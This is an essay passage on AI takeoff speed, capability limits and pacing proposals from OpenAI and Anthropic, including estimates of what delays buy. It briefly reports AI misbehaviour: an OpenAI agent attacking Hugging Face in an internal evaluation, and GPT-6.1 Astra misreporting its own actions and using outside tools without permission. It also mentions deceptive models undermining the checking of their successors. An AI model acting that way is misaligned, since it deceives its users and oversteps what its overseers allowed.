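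One reply is that AI can speed up safety research too. If it made safety researchers ten times as fast, they could do ten years of work in a one-year takeoff. OpenAI is counting on something like this. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, lists the company's first goal as building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

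That might help with the technical part of the preparation, provided that someone can check the AI's safety work. A model that deceives its users would be a poor choice for checking its successor. Faster research would help much less with the rest of the preparation, because parliamentary debate would not speed up as much as research, and workers would still need years to train for a new profession.

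### Gradual release in a fast takeoff

In its 2023 essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI used this reasoning to argue for gradual release. The company would release increasingly powerful systems to the public and learn from each one. People, politicians and institutions would get used to AI while mistakes still did little harm, instead of having to adjust to AGI all at once.

The plan works only if the public gets each model before it has its main effect. In a takeoff driven by automated research, the main effect happens inside the lab, where staff can use a new model to develop the next one as soon as training ends. If a lab held each model back for eight months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, while building a better one every two months, the public would be learning from a system four generations behind the lab's newest.

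Releasing models can also shorten the takeoff. Customers' money pays for more chips, and seeing what is possible encourages rivals, as Altman told Patrick Collison.

Part of the 2023 case still holds, because an accident with a modest system can still change minds before a stronger one exists. Altman called the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July the company's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But OpenAI learned that lesson from an internal evaluation, not from its customers, so the incident supports developing AI slowly more than it supports releasing it gradually.

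Altman's view seems to have shifted in the same direction. In the a16z interview, as Sanders quotes it, he said that limits on self-improvement seemed more important to him than letting everybody use a model before a lab uses it for automated research.

### What a delay would cost

Slowing down would delay the benefits Altman described at the April event, when he spoke of making a decade's scientific progress in a year and curing "a ton of diseases". Around 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, counting only the eight billion people alive today, if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks that risk is 10% could easily believe that a well-used year would do this, but for someone who puts it at 0.5%, even removing the risk entirely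 would not be enough.

A delay could also make things worse by letting a less careful developer take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

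*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On that estimate, a one-year pause could erase the US lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) accepts that the lead is short but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and convince China that the offer was serious, and resume only if the talks failed.

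Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. If a few extra months are enough, an American lead of 6 to 12 months can provide them. If the work takes five years, that lead is far too short, and only a deal can provide enough time.

### Spreading power widely

In February, Altman's remedies were to spread control of AI widely and to set up an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In April, he explained why he favoured wide distribution. Early safety researchers, he said, had pictured very few AIs, so all that mattered was making those few behave. He now expected many AIs and thought society would have to build its own defences, such as systems for detecting new pathogens.

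Altman's clearest example was computer security. AI that can write code can also find security flaws in it, and open-source models will eventually do this for attackers. He imagined a power plant running on software that nobody had understood for 20 years. Labs can prepare by giving new models to trusted defenders first.

This plan works only if defenders get a model long enough before everyone else gets one as good. Suppose open models trail the best private ones by a year, and the plant needs ten months to replace its software. The plant is safe with two months to spare. If AI progress becomes twice as fast everywhere, open models catch up to the same level in six months, but the plant still needs ten months to replace its software.

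If only the leading lab speeds up, the defenders may keep their head start, but the lab gains far more power over everybody else. In one software explosion from the previous section, r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months. A lab nine months ahead of its followers starts with software about three times as efficient as theirs. Near the end of twenty doublings, the same nine-month lead makes its software about a thousand times as efficient. People who receive every model nine months late would have very good AI by today's standards but almost no power compared with the lab.

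Wide distribution therefore protects against misuse reasonably well when progress is slow, but poorly when it is fast. It helps even less with AI that people cannot control. If a model deceives its users, giving it to a million companies puts the same deceptive model in all of them.

The proposed agency would address that problem more directly. The two remedies are in some tension, since the nuclear agency exists partly to stop dangerous technology from spreading. They are compatible if countries share the use of AI but restrict who can build the most powerful systems. OpenAI's 2023 *Governance of superintelligence* already combined strong public oversight of the most powerful systems with wide freedom for individual users.

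Time is also a problem for an international AI agency. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and it was established in July 1957. An AI agency that took as long, counting from Altman's keynote, would open in the autumn of 2029, after the date he gave for early superintelligence. Its job would also be harder than that of the nuclear inspectors, because a lab can copy an algorithm in seconds and inspectors can't weigh it as they can nuclear material. Chips are easier to track, which is one reason to regulate computing power instead.

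### Limits on how smart AI may get

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

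The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Such limits would lengthen a takeoff by making labs wait at each threshold. Five six-month delays would stretch a two-year takeoff to four and a half years. If labs could pass each test in two weeks, five tests would add ten weeks. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, so it is unclear how long a delay they had in mind.

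They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, alongside other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower score is better. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Pachocki, who had proposed the measure a week earlier, admits it is hard to compare across labs and does not capture gains from written reasoning.

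Those are serious gaps. A lab could stay within a perplexity limit and keep making its models smarter through reinforcement learning, as Anthropic did with its Sonnet models. Perplexity is also an odd measure for a limit "relative to people", because language models were already better than people at predicting text when they were still much worse at most intellectual work.

Altman went further in the a16z interview, released on 6 December. He said his confidence that "we push the button on full RSI and nothing goes wrong" was "not super-high", and he wanted limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement (RSI) could go. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as asking for "common limits", meaning limits shared by all the labs. Sanders reports that he wanted governments to impose a limit on intelligence. According to Faisal, the 30 November post had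 not mentioned government involvement.

Altman called himself a natural-born accelerationist and presented the cap as a conclusion he regretted. He did not think the cap had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter. This expectation is the most speculative part of his proposal. If people's understanding improves more slowly than safety research does, a cap defined relative to people could last much longer than he suggests.

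### Six weeks, or two to three days

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He also said Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

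Lifland estimated how much time each measure would buy.

| Measure | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait for new models throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research arrives 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later |
| A 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later, respectively |

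The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues, and its staff can spend those weeks improving their methods for the run that starts in January. A wait affects research more directly because the people building the next model can't use the best new one. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, which had badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research in 2026. Lifland thinks it also slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. Even if the true effect were five times as large, the delay would gain about two weeks.

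Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring how much Anthropic gives up, while Lifland was measuring how much the world gains. They can both be right, because a delay can be a large sacrifice for one company and still hardly slow the field.

Olle Häggström, a longtime writer on AI risk, was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, which is little time to solve a problem that Pachocki says no lab has adequately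 solved.

### A speed that OpenAI helps to set

Altman is warning about a pace that his company helps set. Landymore (2026) made this point sarcastically in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*: "If only there was someone who could do something ..." The complaint is stronger because OpenAI is doing more than keeping up with its rivals. It has chosen to build an automated researcher by March 2028, and such a system is the most likely cause of the fast takeoff that Altman fears.

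Altman argues in his defence that one company cannot slow the field. If OpenAI stopped, he says, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would carry on, and the most cautious lab would lose its influence over what followed. He and Brockman want shared rules so that careful labs do not fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

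In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to a similar defence from Anthropic. He argues that a safety-minded company at the front may encourage others to copy its good practices, but also makes them race harder. His argument applies to OpenAI too.

Each side can cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled the release on 28 September. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

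OpenAI gave up a stronger product days or weeks before its launch, though no law required it to. That makes it hard to believe that the company's safety talk is only marketing. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The next company to face the choice might decide differently, or be short of money.

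Later events support Altman's claim that one company cannot slow the field. Google kept launching versions of Gemini 4 that autumn, so customers could still get new models even though OpenAI had held one back. OpenAI hardly slowed down either. It turned to future models that it expected to be more capable, and by 24 November Google's researchers had published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Cancelling a release also withholds a model only from the public. If OpenAI's researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra in their own work, cancelling its release did not slow the research that could produce a fast takeoff. The September pause in training is better evidence that the company will slow down when it is worried.

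Altman is right that OpenAI cannot stop the race alone, but the company should still do what it can. It could adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait tomorrow while losing little. It could also promise to wait 90 days if Anthropic and Google DeepMind did the same, and it would lose nothing if they refused. The proposal of 30 November has no number or date that a rival could agree to.
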